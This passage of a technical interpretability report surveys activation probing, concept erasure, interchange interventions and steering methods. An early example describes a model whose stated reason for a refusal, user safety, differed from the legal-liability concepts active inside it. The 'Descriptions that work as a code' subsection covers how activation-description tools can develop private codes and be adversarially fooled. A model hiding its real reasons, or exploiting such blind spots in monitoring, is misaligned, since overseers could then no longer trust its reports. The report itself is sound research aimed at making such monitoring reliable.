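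The *predictive concept decoder* of Huang, Choi and colleagues puts a bottleneck between the activations and the language model that answers questions about them. For each token, a linear encoder selects the 16 most active of 32,768 learned directions, and the language model receives only those. The researchers first train both parts to predict the text that follows, then fine-tune the language model on questions. The decoder answered questions about users' age and gender roughly as well as a LatentQA reader that received whole activations.

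A person can check each answer because it depends on a short list of directions. For example, when a model refused a harmful request, the model's stated reason was the user's safety. The decoder's answer was legal liability, and directions associated with liability were indeed active.

In the terms of this report, both methods are decoding probes that output language. They can also answer many questions from their own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the answers come from the activations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and a question about a fact, such as a country's currency. The model answered correctly 64% of the time on average, the same as a LatentQA reader that received the activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. A good score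 on these questions is therefore no evidence that the reader has learned anything about the other model.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the model under study, but not the LatentQA reader, on biographies of invented people.

| Biographies given to the model under study | Reader's accuracy on country of origin |
|---|---|
| Details that fit the person's name | 72% |
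| The same details, shuffled among people | 3% |
| Invented names and invented details | 0% |

The reader did well only when it could guess the country from the name. When the details were shuffled, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the other model had learned. The activations may not have contained some of the invented facts, since even a linear probe trained on a similar dataset recovered such details only 18–38% of the time.

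The reverse experiment avoids this weakness. The reader learned the invented facts but the model under study did not, so that model's activations could not contain them. The reader still gave the invented details 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but the reader could only have learned those options from its own training.

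### Whether reconstruction rules out invented claims

A natural language autoencoder might help with this problem, because a claim unrelated to the activation should not help to rebuild it. Some evidence supports this. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the first stage of training, and fewer than 100 steps of reconstruction training removed it completely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims.

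False claims on the right topic are much harder to remove. In another experiment, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* began training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with deliberately false descriptions. It ended up explaining 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 after normal training, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with normal training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were more reliable, but only 64% of their claims about themes and 24% of their claims about details were plausible.

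One likely explanation is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct words. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly. An autoencoder initially trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that token, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by replacing each with a false one and measuring the effect on the reconstruction. For a publicly released autoencoder, only about 2% of specific claims made a noticeable difference. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed many claims about topics that the activations were known to contain. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction depended more on the general topic than on the details.

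We would expect this from a score based on variance. Some concepts, such as grammatical class, account for little of the variance. A false claim about one of them would barely lower the score of an autoencoder that already leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, even if the model's output depended on that concept. Rebuilding the whole activation is therefore a weak test of any one sentence in a description, even though it is a demanding test of the description as a whole.

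Still, the descriptions can contain information that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the historical period of a book, the native language of an essay's writer and the age group of a blogger. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The text-only baseline that matched LatentQA was therefore less accurate than the autoencoder here. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was in the text, and Qwen had picked it up but could not report it when asked.

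Longer training did not always help. Scores for identifying the historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose early and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation had displaced details useful to a reader. They made the claims more accurate by adding a short final phase in which another model checked the descriptions against the text and rewarded true claims. This check works only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about the model's own processing this way.

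### Descriptions that work as a code

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could also settle on a private code. Suppose that the verbaliser always wrote "true" where it meant "false" and the reverse, and that the reconstructor always swapped the words back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a person would misread every description that used those words. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general result. If π is any consistent relabelling of texts that can be undone, V the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

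R(π⁻¹(π(V(x)))) = R(V(x)).

The reconstruction is identical, so no reconstruction score can show that the words have their ordinary meaning.

Codes are a practical concern. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the first stage of training, the text in some runs became garbled while the variance explained went up. With that stage included, they found little sign of a code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which rules out a code that depends on exact wording or order. These tests would not detect the swap of "true" and "false", because a faithful paraphrase or translation keeps the swapped meaning.

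Dingeto looked for codes in small models trained on template stories, where every fact was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. When Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser, the share of claims in the coded positions that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims affected it as much as before. The false wording was therefore a convention between the two models that had trained together.

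Denamganaï tried a similar swap on released autoencoders for two larger models. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor recovered activations from the descriptions about as accurately as the original did. For Gemma-3-12B, the original had some advantage, which suggests that the descriptions rely partly on a private convention. In both cases, the bigger problem was missing detail. Given a Qwen description, automated judges could usually identify the conversation it came from. But when they had to pick a true summary of the conversation over versions with one or two altered claims, their scores were only 12% of the way from chance to perfect with Qwen descriptions and about 25% with Gemma descriptions, compared with 92–100% when they read the conversation itself.

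Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. A linear probe could decode this from the activations of both models, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint. For these two models, the probe result counts against Bazzani and Mossing's suggestion that activations may contain little information of this kind.

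A decoding probe can therefore check a description. Dingeto gave Pythia-160M extra training that kept chosen content easy to decode, then used a separate linear probe to check claims about that content. The probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without the extra training. An adversary then edited false descriptions so that activations could be reconstructed well from them, which removed about 87% of the penalty for false descriptions. The probe still detected the false claims with an AUC of 0.95. This check covers only content chosen in advance, whereas descriptions are appealing mainly because they can raise possibilities nobody had thought to test.

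## Removing or swapping a concept inside the model

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the part of the activation they identified with a probe and compare the outputs before and after. They can remove the concept, for example so that activations for singular and plural subjects no longer differ, and see whether the model performs worse. They can also replace the concept's value with its value from another input and see whether the output changes to match.

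### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it still predicted words. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works in rounds. In each round they train a linear classifier to read the property and then delete the direction it reads from every activation. For a single weight vector w, the deletion is

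x′ = x − w(w·x)/(w·w),

after which w·x′ is always 0. They train a new classifier on what is left and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label by more than a point.

Almost any damage to an activation could make predictions worse, so a control deletes the same number of random directions. In the first version of the test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94% before any deletion.

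| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
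| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A property's probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing it (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, the test could detect only a very strong relation, and the effects are hard to compare because the number of deleted directions ranged from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are clearer evidence, because a probe could read them well but removing them did no harm. BERT may still use them in earlier layers, since removing them from the middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when the word was hidden.

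This report's definition of use requires the output to change in the matching way, not just to get worse. Elazar and colleagues checked this in BERT by hiding the word and removing the 12 part-of-speech tags. Overall accuracy fell from 57% to 33%. It fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT often put content words where function words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 conjunctions, determiners and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that a tagger labelled as nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. We would expect these mistakes from a model that has lost information about parts of speech.

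A second control gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. With the word visible, this fully restored accuracy for the 12 tags. For grammatical relations it restored accuracy only to 74%, so the 738 deletions had also destroyed other information.

### When random deletions do more harm

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and compared three ways of removing a property. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all the others. LEACE, explained below, deletes just as few directions. Each cell shows how well the model predicts words after the property is removed, then after the matching random deletions.

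| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With repeated projection, random deletions did more harm than the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the test could not show that BERT used them. It took 779 and 765 projections to remove these two properties, in a space of only 768 dimensions. The other two methods made 12 to 45 deletions. Their random controls hardly changed the predictions, while removing the property lowered performance by 4 to 29 points. BERT appears to use all three properties, but much less than the original drops of up to 87 points suggested. These figures come from a single run, though other runs gave similar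 results.

### Why deleting a probe's direction can fail

The earlier two-channel example shows why repeated projection needs so many rounds. In it, the pattern is (1, 0), the filter is (1, 2) and the gap between the class averages is (3, 0).

Suppose a researcher deletes the filter. Its product with the gap is 3, and its squared length is 5, so the deletion subtracts 3/5 of (1, 2) from the gap:

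(3, 0) − 0.6 × (1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2).

Most of the gap remains, and a new classifier can use it.

| Direction deleted | Remaining gap between class averages | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | About 99% |
| Filter, (1, 2) | (2.4, −1.2) | About 90% |
| Pattern, (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% |

A second round would delete (2, −1), the direction the new classifier uses. The two deleted directions span the whole space, so this would remove the concept along with everything else, including the second channel, which the concept never affected. Deleting the pattern instead removes the concept in one step and leaves the second channel untouched.

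Repeated projection deletes filters, whereas mean projection deletes patterns.

### The smallest change that removes a concept

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear removal succeeds, meaning no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for the usual convex losses, replacing each activation with its class average never raises a linear probe's average loss. If the averages are equal, the probe then receives the same input every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

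Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations. For one two-valued concept and activations with their overall average subtracted, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − a (w·x)/(w·a),

where w is the filter and a is the pattern. The filter estimates how much of the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-channel example,

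x′ = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ + 2x₂)(1, 0) = (−2x₂, x₂).

LEACE's average squared change is 2.67, compared with 3.27 for deleting the first channel. LEACE changes less because it keeps the part of the first channel that is predictable from the second. The best linear eraser therefore needs both the decoding direction and the encoding direction.

A researcher who knows the label of every input can make a still smaller edit by subtracting the encoding probe's prediction from each activation. In the example, this subtracts (1.5, 0) from one class and (−1.5, 0) from the other, for an average squared change of 2.25. The remaining activation is the encoding probe's error.

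The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11 and repeated projection at layer 6. Even if every method agreed on the layer, that would not show where the model processes the concept, because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, removing part of speech from an early layer will impair a model that processes it several layers later.

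LEACE does so little damage that it can be applied at every layer in turn, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They measured the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, scrubbing raised it from 0.62 to 3.20. Guessing tokens from their frequency alone would give a loss of only 2.66 on the same text. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, because it could still use the topic and the preceding words. Scrubbing therefore probably damaged Pythia in other ways too.

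### What linear erasure leaves behind

Making the averages equal can still leave information about the concept in the activations. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for singular subjects and is +1 or −1 at random for plural ones. Both averages are 0, so linear erasure changes nothing, but squaring the number distinguishes singular from plural. Fel and colleagues found that projection and LEACE could both leave a concept in the covariance of an image model's activations, where a quadratic probe recovered it. The model's later layers are nonlinear and could recover it too. The model may therefore still be using the concept even if linear erasure has no effect on the output.

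Even some linear scores can stay informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers a probe's average loss but not its AUC, which depends on ranking. If the score is 0 for every singular subject, 1 for two-thirds of plural subjects, and −2 for the other third, both groups average 0. But a random plural example still scores higher than a random singular one two-thirds of the time, so the AUC is 0.67.

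### Removing the wrong concept

Removal can also fail because the probe puts weight on the features of a correlated concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept has its own dimensions in the activation and those dimensions are enough to predict it perfectly.

A probe's direction can differ from the concept's because the usual training methods favour a wide margin between the classes. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first carrying the concept and the second a different property, and the hardest examples to separate are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These points are 2 apart along the first number but 2.8 apart along the diagonal, so training tilts the probe towards the diagonal. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some of the other property and leaves some of the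 concept.

To test how much this matters, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept to be removed had only one value, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the removed concept was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, which is chance. A classifier that detected contradictions also fell to chance when the researchers removed information about whether negation words were present, unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for removal. Amnesic probing would have led to the false conclusion that these classifiers used the removed concepts. Deleting random directions as a control does little to prevent this error, because random directions seldom coincide with the one feature that the task depends on.

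Stopping the removal early can make a classifier depend more on another feature. In one run with the number-word classifier, the two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal, because the partial deletions had mixed the two features.

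LEACE makes every number in the activation uncorrelated with the concept, so it must alter any feature that happens to correlate with the concept in the data. It has this problem even though it doesn't use a trained probe's margin. As with a difference of means, the remedy is to balance the examples.

### Swapping in a value from another input

Swapping a concept lets researchers test a more specific prediction than removing it, where they can predict only that the model will lose an ability. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at a certain location. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation from that location, and pastes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis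 is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

This is an *interchange intervention*. Its score, *interchange accuracy*, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. If the swap had only disrupted the model's computation, the model would be very unlikely to output 12.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". One proposal was that BERT works out how the two objects are related, for example that "angry baker" is narrower than "baker", and then uses the result. Probes found this relation at nearly all the places tested, even after subtracting a control task's accuracy, but swaps succeeded at only a few. The best was at a single token in the fourth layer, where the proposal still held for only some of the examples.

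Swapping a whole activation moves everything in it, and swapping single numbers assumes that each concept has its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns which directions to swap. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activation is

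x′ = x_base + VVᵀ(x_source − x_base).

The activation after a swap matches the source input's along a chosen set of directions and the base input's along all others. The search starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the network's output after each swap matches the prediction. The network stays fixed. Unlike a decoding or encoding probe, this method chooses directions by their effect on the output. The researcher must choose the number of directions, though a later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns this number.

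The first test used a small network that received two pairs of objects and output "true" when the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither. Learned directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, while the best groups of individual neurons found by a search reached 60%. The researchers then tried to split the direction for "the first pair is equal" into parts that identified the objects, but scored only around 50%, which showed that the network had stored the relation itself.

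In a BERT model trained to judge pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", swapping a proposed variable, "the first word entails the second", also gave 100% interchange accuracy. But this time the swapped directions split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. BERT had stored the two words separately, and swapping both also swapped the relation between them. Perfect interchange accuracy can therefore support a wrong description of what the network stores, unless the researcher also tests more detailed alternatives.

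Researchers also use swaps as a common test for comparing methods. *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), uses interchange interventions to score how well each method finds the part of an activation that carries a given variable. Distributed alignment search did best, which is partly to be expected because it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the activation's individual numbers.

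### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers probed a network and then changed what the probe had found. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, mostly from 20 million randomly played games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. A legal move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips them to the player's colour, so the legal moves depend on the colour of every disc. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without a quarter of all possible games predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

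A nonlinear probe could read the board from the activations with an error of 1.7% per square at the best layer, compared with about 25% for a network with random weights. To test for use, Li and colleagues chose one square, say E6, and changed its disc from white to black inside the network. They adjusted the activation at the last move in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the edited board and α is the step size. The new probe reading proves nothing, since the edit was designed to produce it. The evidence is in the next move. The edited board has a different set of legal moves, and the network's predictions shifted towards that set.

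A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and Lee, 2023) used linear probes for "mine" and "yours". It showed that adding the corresponding vectors to the activations also changes the predicted moves.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) explains what the first linear probes, for black and white, had detected. It compares each probe with a baseline that uses where the players placed their discs but ignores all the flips. Placement alone can account for the accuracy of the probe for black and white, whereas the probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered 92% of what the baseline missed. The first linear probes had therefore found some real information, but not the part that requires tracking the flips.

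A successful edit does not show that its direction is the only one that would work. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello variants and fitted separate board probes for each variant. One variant's probe weights could edit the board in another variant nearly as well as that variant's own weights, even when the two probes were only moderately similar. An edit only has to push the activation far enough along the direction the model uses, and many other directions overlap with that one.

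### Activations that the model never produces

Removing grammatical number moves the activation to a point between the singular and plural averages. Few nouns in BERT's training text are neither singular nor plural, so its later layers have had little training on such activations and may produce wrong output for that reason alone. Deleting random directions is an imperfect control for this, because a random direction in a large space usually carries little of the variation, so deleting it barely moves the activation.

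Swaps are safer because each part comes from a real run, but the combination can still be new. If two numbers in a layer are always equal and the researcher swaps only one of them, the later layers may receive (1, −1), which no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. The mismatch is harmless if it lies in directions that have no effect on the output, which the paper calls the behavioural null-space. Otherwise, the researcher may be studying behaviour that the model never shows in normal use.

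### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described the most worrying example in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A small network can show how it arises. Let the concept c be +1 or −1, and let the layer under study have the activation (c, 0). Later layers also receive c by a route that bypasses this layer. They don't use the first number in the activation. They multiply the second number by 3, add the c from the other route, and output the sign of the total. Since the second number is always 0, the output is always c and does not depend on the layer under study.

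Now swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with c = 1 in the base input and c = −1 in the source. The difference between the activations is (−2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (−1, −1). The new activation is

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1).

The total is now 3 × (−1) + 1 = −2, so the output switches to −1, as predicted. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so interchange accuracy is 100%. The diagonal combines a number that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in language models, in tasks such as recalling facts or choosing the right name to complete a sentence.

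In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the earlier paper's definition of an "illusion" is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also argued that the cases found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every direction with an inactive component, but the small network still shows that interchange accuracy alone can't prove that a layer takes part in the model's normal computation. In this network, comparing the swapped activations with those from real inputs exposes the problem. The second number is 0 on every real input, so a swap that sets it to −1 creates an activation that the model never produces.

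A powerful search makes such accidents more likely. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on networks with random weights, which performed their task at chance. The search found nothing in small networks, but it could find directions that controlled the output once a layer had many times more numbers than the 16 in the input. Scores on held-out inputs and a comparison with an untrained network are therefore as useful for swaps as for probes.

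### Backup computation

Removing a concept can also have little effect even when the model uses it, because other parts of the network make up for the loss. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the later layers could again read most of it, and their accuracy was only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. Later layers could rebuild the property from nonlinear traces or from other tokens, whose activations still reflected the words around them.

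When Li and colleagues edited the board state in Othello-GPT, later layers partly undid an edit made at one layer, because each layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point onwards. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that one layer may be enough to read a representation, but controlling it may require changes at several, because the network builds and uses it gradually.

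Some networks have backup components that become active only when others are disabled, so disabling a component can make it seem unimportant even if the network normally uses it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified the attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they disabled those heads, the model still did the task well because other heads took over the copying.

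Erasing the concept at every layer leaves less opportunity for such repairs, but it also pushes the model further from its normal activations, as the Pythia results suggest. Erasure therefore tends to understate how much a model uses a concept when applied at a single layer, and to overstate it when applied at every layer.

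## Which direction gives the better handle on behaviour

The interventions in the previous section mostly remove a concept or swap its value. A simpler intervention, called *steering*, adds a direction to the activation while the model runs. This direction can be the filter, which a decoding probe uses to read the concept, or the pattern, along which the activations move when the concept changes. In most direct comparisons, the pattern (usually estimated as a difference of means) works better for steering, and the filter works better for detecting the concept. Both results have exceptions, and successful steering does not by itself show that a model normally relies on the concept.

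The two-channel example shows how the filter can mislead. The concept changes only x₁, so the pattern is (1, 0), but the filter is (1, 2). Suppose that two networks compute different outputs from this activation:

| Network's output | Average effect of changing the concept | Effect of adding the pattern | Effect of adding the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | None | None | +2 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | +6 | +2 | None |

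Adding the filter would suggest that the network that outputs x₂ uses the concept and the other network does not, when the reverse is true. Adding the pattern gives the right answer for both networks.

### Truth and sentiment in language models

The best-known early comparison is *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent true and false statements. They found that the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had more effect on the models' outputs than the weights of a logistic regression probe. To read truth from the activations, they also used a filter, which was this difference adjusted by the covariance.

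Sadeghi and Becker extended this comparison to their family of directions, which runs from the filter to the difference of means as the penalty λ grows. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just under halfway through each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

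A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so the directions were compared at strengths that produced the same side effect. This side effect was the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance within each class, with an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger, which gives a direction much nearer the difference of means. The table shows how strongly the direction at the smaller λ steered, as a percentage of the effect of the difference of means.

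| Concept | Model | Different texts for probing and steering | Same texts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The comparison depends on which texts are used to estimate the directions. In the main sentiment experiment, Sadeghi and Becker estimated them from the first 120 words of each review but steered on prompts made from the first 24. Some directions between the two ends then steered 27–56% better than the difference of means. When the same texts were used for estimation and steering, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

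The 130% result for Gemma is an exception, but it mostly reflects a weak difference of means. Removing an instruction from the steering prompt had cut that direction's effect by about two-thirds. Even for Gemma, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were.

The filter's low cosine similarity with the difference of means, only 0.25–0.46, explains much of its weakness, although its smaller side effect allowed a push 1.3–1.5 times as strong. If only the part of a push along the difference of means changes the answer, the filter should have 38% of that direction's effect on truthfulness in Llama and 33% in Qwen. The measured values were 21% and 25%.

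These experiments measured changes in probability, which may be too small to change the model's answer. They also used filters computed from a formula, so a probe trained by gradient descent could behave somewhat differently.

### Testing hundreds of concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for both detection and steering. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. They computed a difference of means and trained a linear probe on the same activations, then used each direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations.

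Another language model rated each steered output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the instruction scores badly.

Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, which seems to contradict the advantage of filters. Sadeghi and Becker say that, on the benchmark, the two directions detect about equally well but have different effects as interventions. The training setup may explain why the probe had no advantage. It had few texts to learn from, and every token in a positive text was labelled positive, including words such as "the". The benchmark also scored each text by its highest-scoring token, whereas Sadeghi and Becker found that reading only the last token separated their classes better.

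Ordinary prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning and then the methods that changed activations. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference of means at both detecting concepts and steering, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) later reported that they can outperform simple baselines. The best activation method, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text that expresses it, so one direction can do fairly well at both tasks if training rewards both.

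Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, investigated why some directions steer poorly. They studied 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and split the effect of a small push v into three factors:

effect ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv).

J describes how the model's output scores respond to small changes in the activation, and r marks the tokens that express the concept. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by the probability p that the model gives it.

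- *Capacity*, σ_p(Jv), is how much the push changes the output at all.
- *Responsiveness*, σ_p(r), depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. It is small when they have almost no probability or almost all of it.
- *Alignment*, Corr_p(r, Jv), is whether the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens rather than others.

Later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, typically the equivalent of 23 to 47 out of several thousand. Differences of means had 26% more capacity than the weights of linear probes and 90% more than random directions. Some of the steering advantage of differences of means may therefore come from pointing where the model is generally sensitive, rather than from capturing the concept more accurately. Sadeghi and Becker partly control for this by holding the side effect fixed, so a direction that changes every output must be applied more weakly.

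Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. The restriction improved median steering scores by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, often making the probes about as good at steering as difference of means. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had put much of their weight on directions that help prediction slightly but have little effect on the model's output.

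### Image classifiers with a known shortcut

In image models, researchers can add or remove a concept from a picture and see exactly how the activations change. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns and filters with the true direction of that change. In one dataset, they stamped the date on 1% of the melanoma images, which encouraged classifiers to use the stamp as a shortcut. In another, they brightened some X-rays of children's hands.

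At every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The pattern also stayed the same across the common methods the researchers used to rescale the activations, while the filter changed.

They also tested whether each direction could reveal which features a network uses. They generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a green wing of a certain shape. All the other parts were random, so an accurate classifier had to use the defining part. They scored a network's reliance on a concept by how often a small move along the concept's direction would raise the score of the class. The patterns gave the maximum reliance score in all three networks. The filters matched them in ResNet18 but understated the reliance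 in VGG16 and EfficientNet. This is unusually good evidence about estimators, because the experiment determined which feature the networks had to use.

Pahde and colleagues then fine-tuned classifiers with a penalty on using the shortcut's direction. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on test images that all contained the shortcut.

| Network and shortcut | No correction | Best of four filters | Pattern |
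|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, date stamp | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| ResNet18, brightness | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| EfficientNet, date stamp | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| EfficientNet, brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The pattern did best in three of the four cases, but correcting with it sometimes lowered accuracy. ResNet18's accuracy on skin images without date stamps fell from 84% to 76% after correction with the pattern, compared with 82–84% after correction with the filters.

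Fel and colleagues ran a similar test in which the training labels gave no clue about which feature to use. In their version of Waterbirds, a dataset for telling land birds from water birds, all 2,066 training images showed land birds on land and water birds on water. The test images showed each bird on both backgrounds. They kept an image model called DINOv2 frozen and trained a small classifier, or readout, on its activations. During training, they penalised the readout's reliance on the background along a chosen direction v. The penalty was the average of

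((∇s·v)(x·v))²,

where s is the readout's score and ∇s shows how it responds to small changes in the activation x.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background scored lowest. Penalising the least-squares filter gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one. Penalising the weights of a logistic regression probe worked better. Accuracy was highest on a broad plateau that began around the difference of means, which by itself gave over 95% with a linear readout and over 94% with a nonlinear one. Putting slightly more weight on variance than the difference of means does raised accuracy with the nonlinear readout by about 1.5 points.

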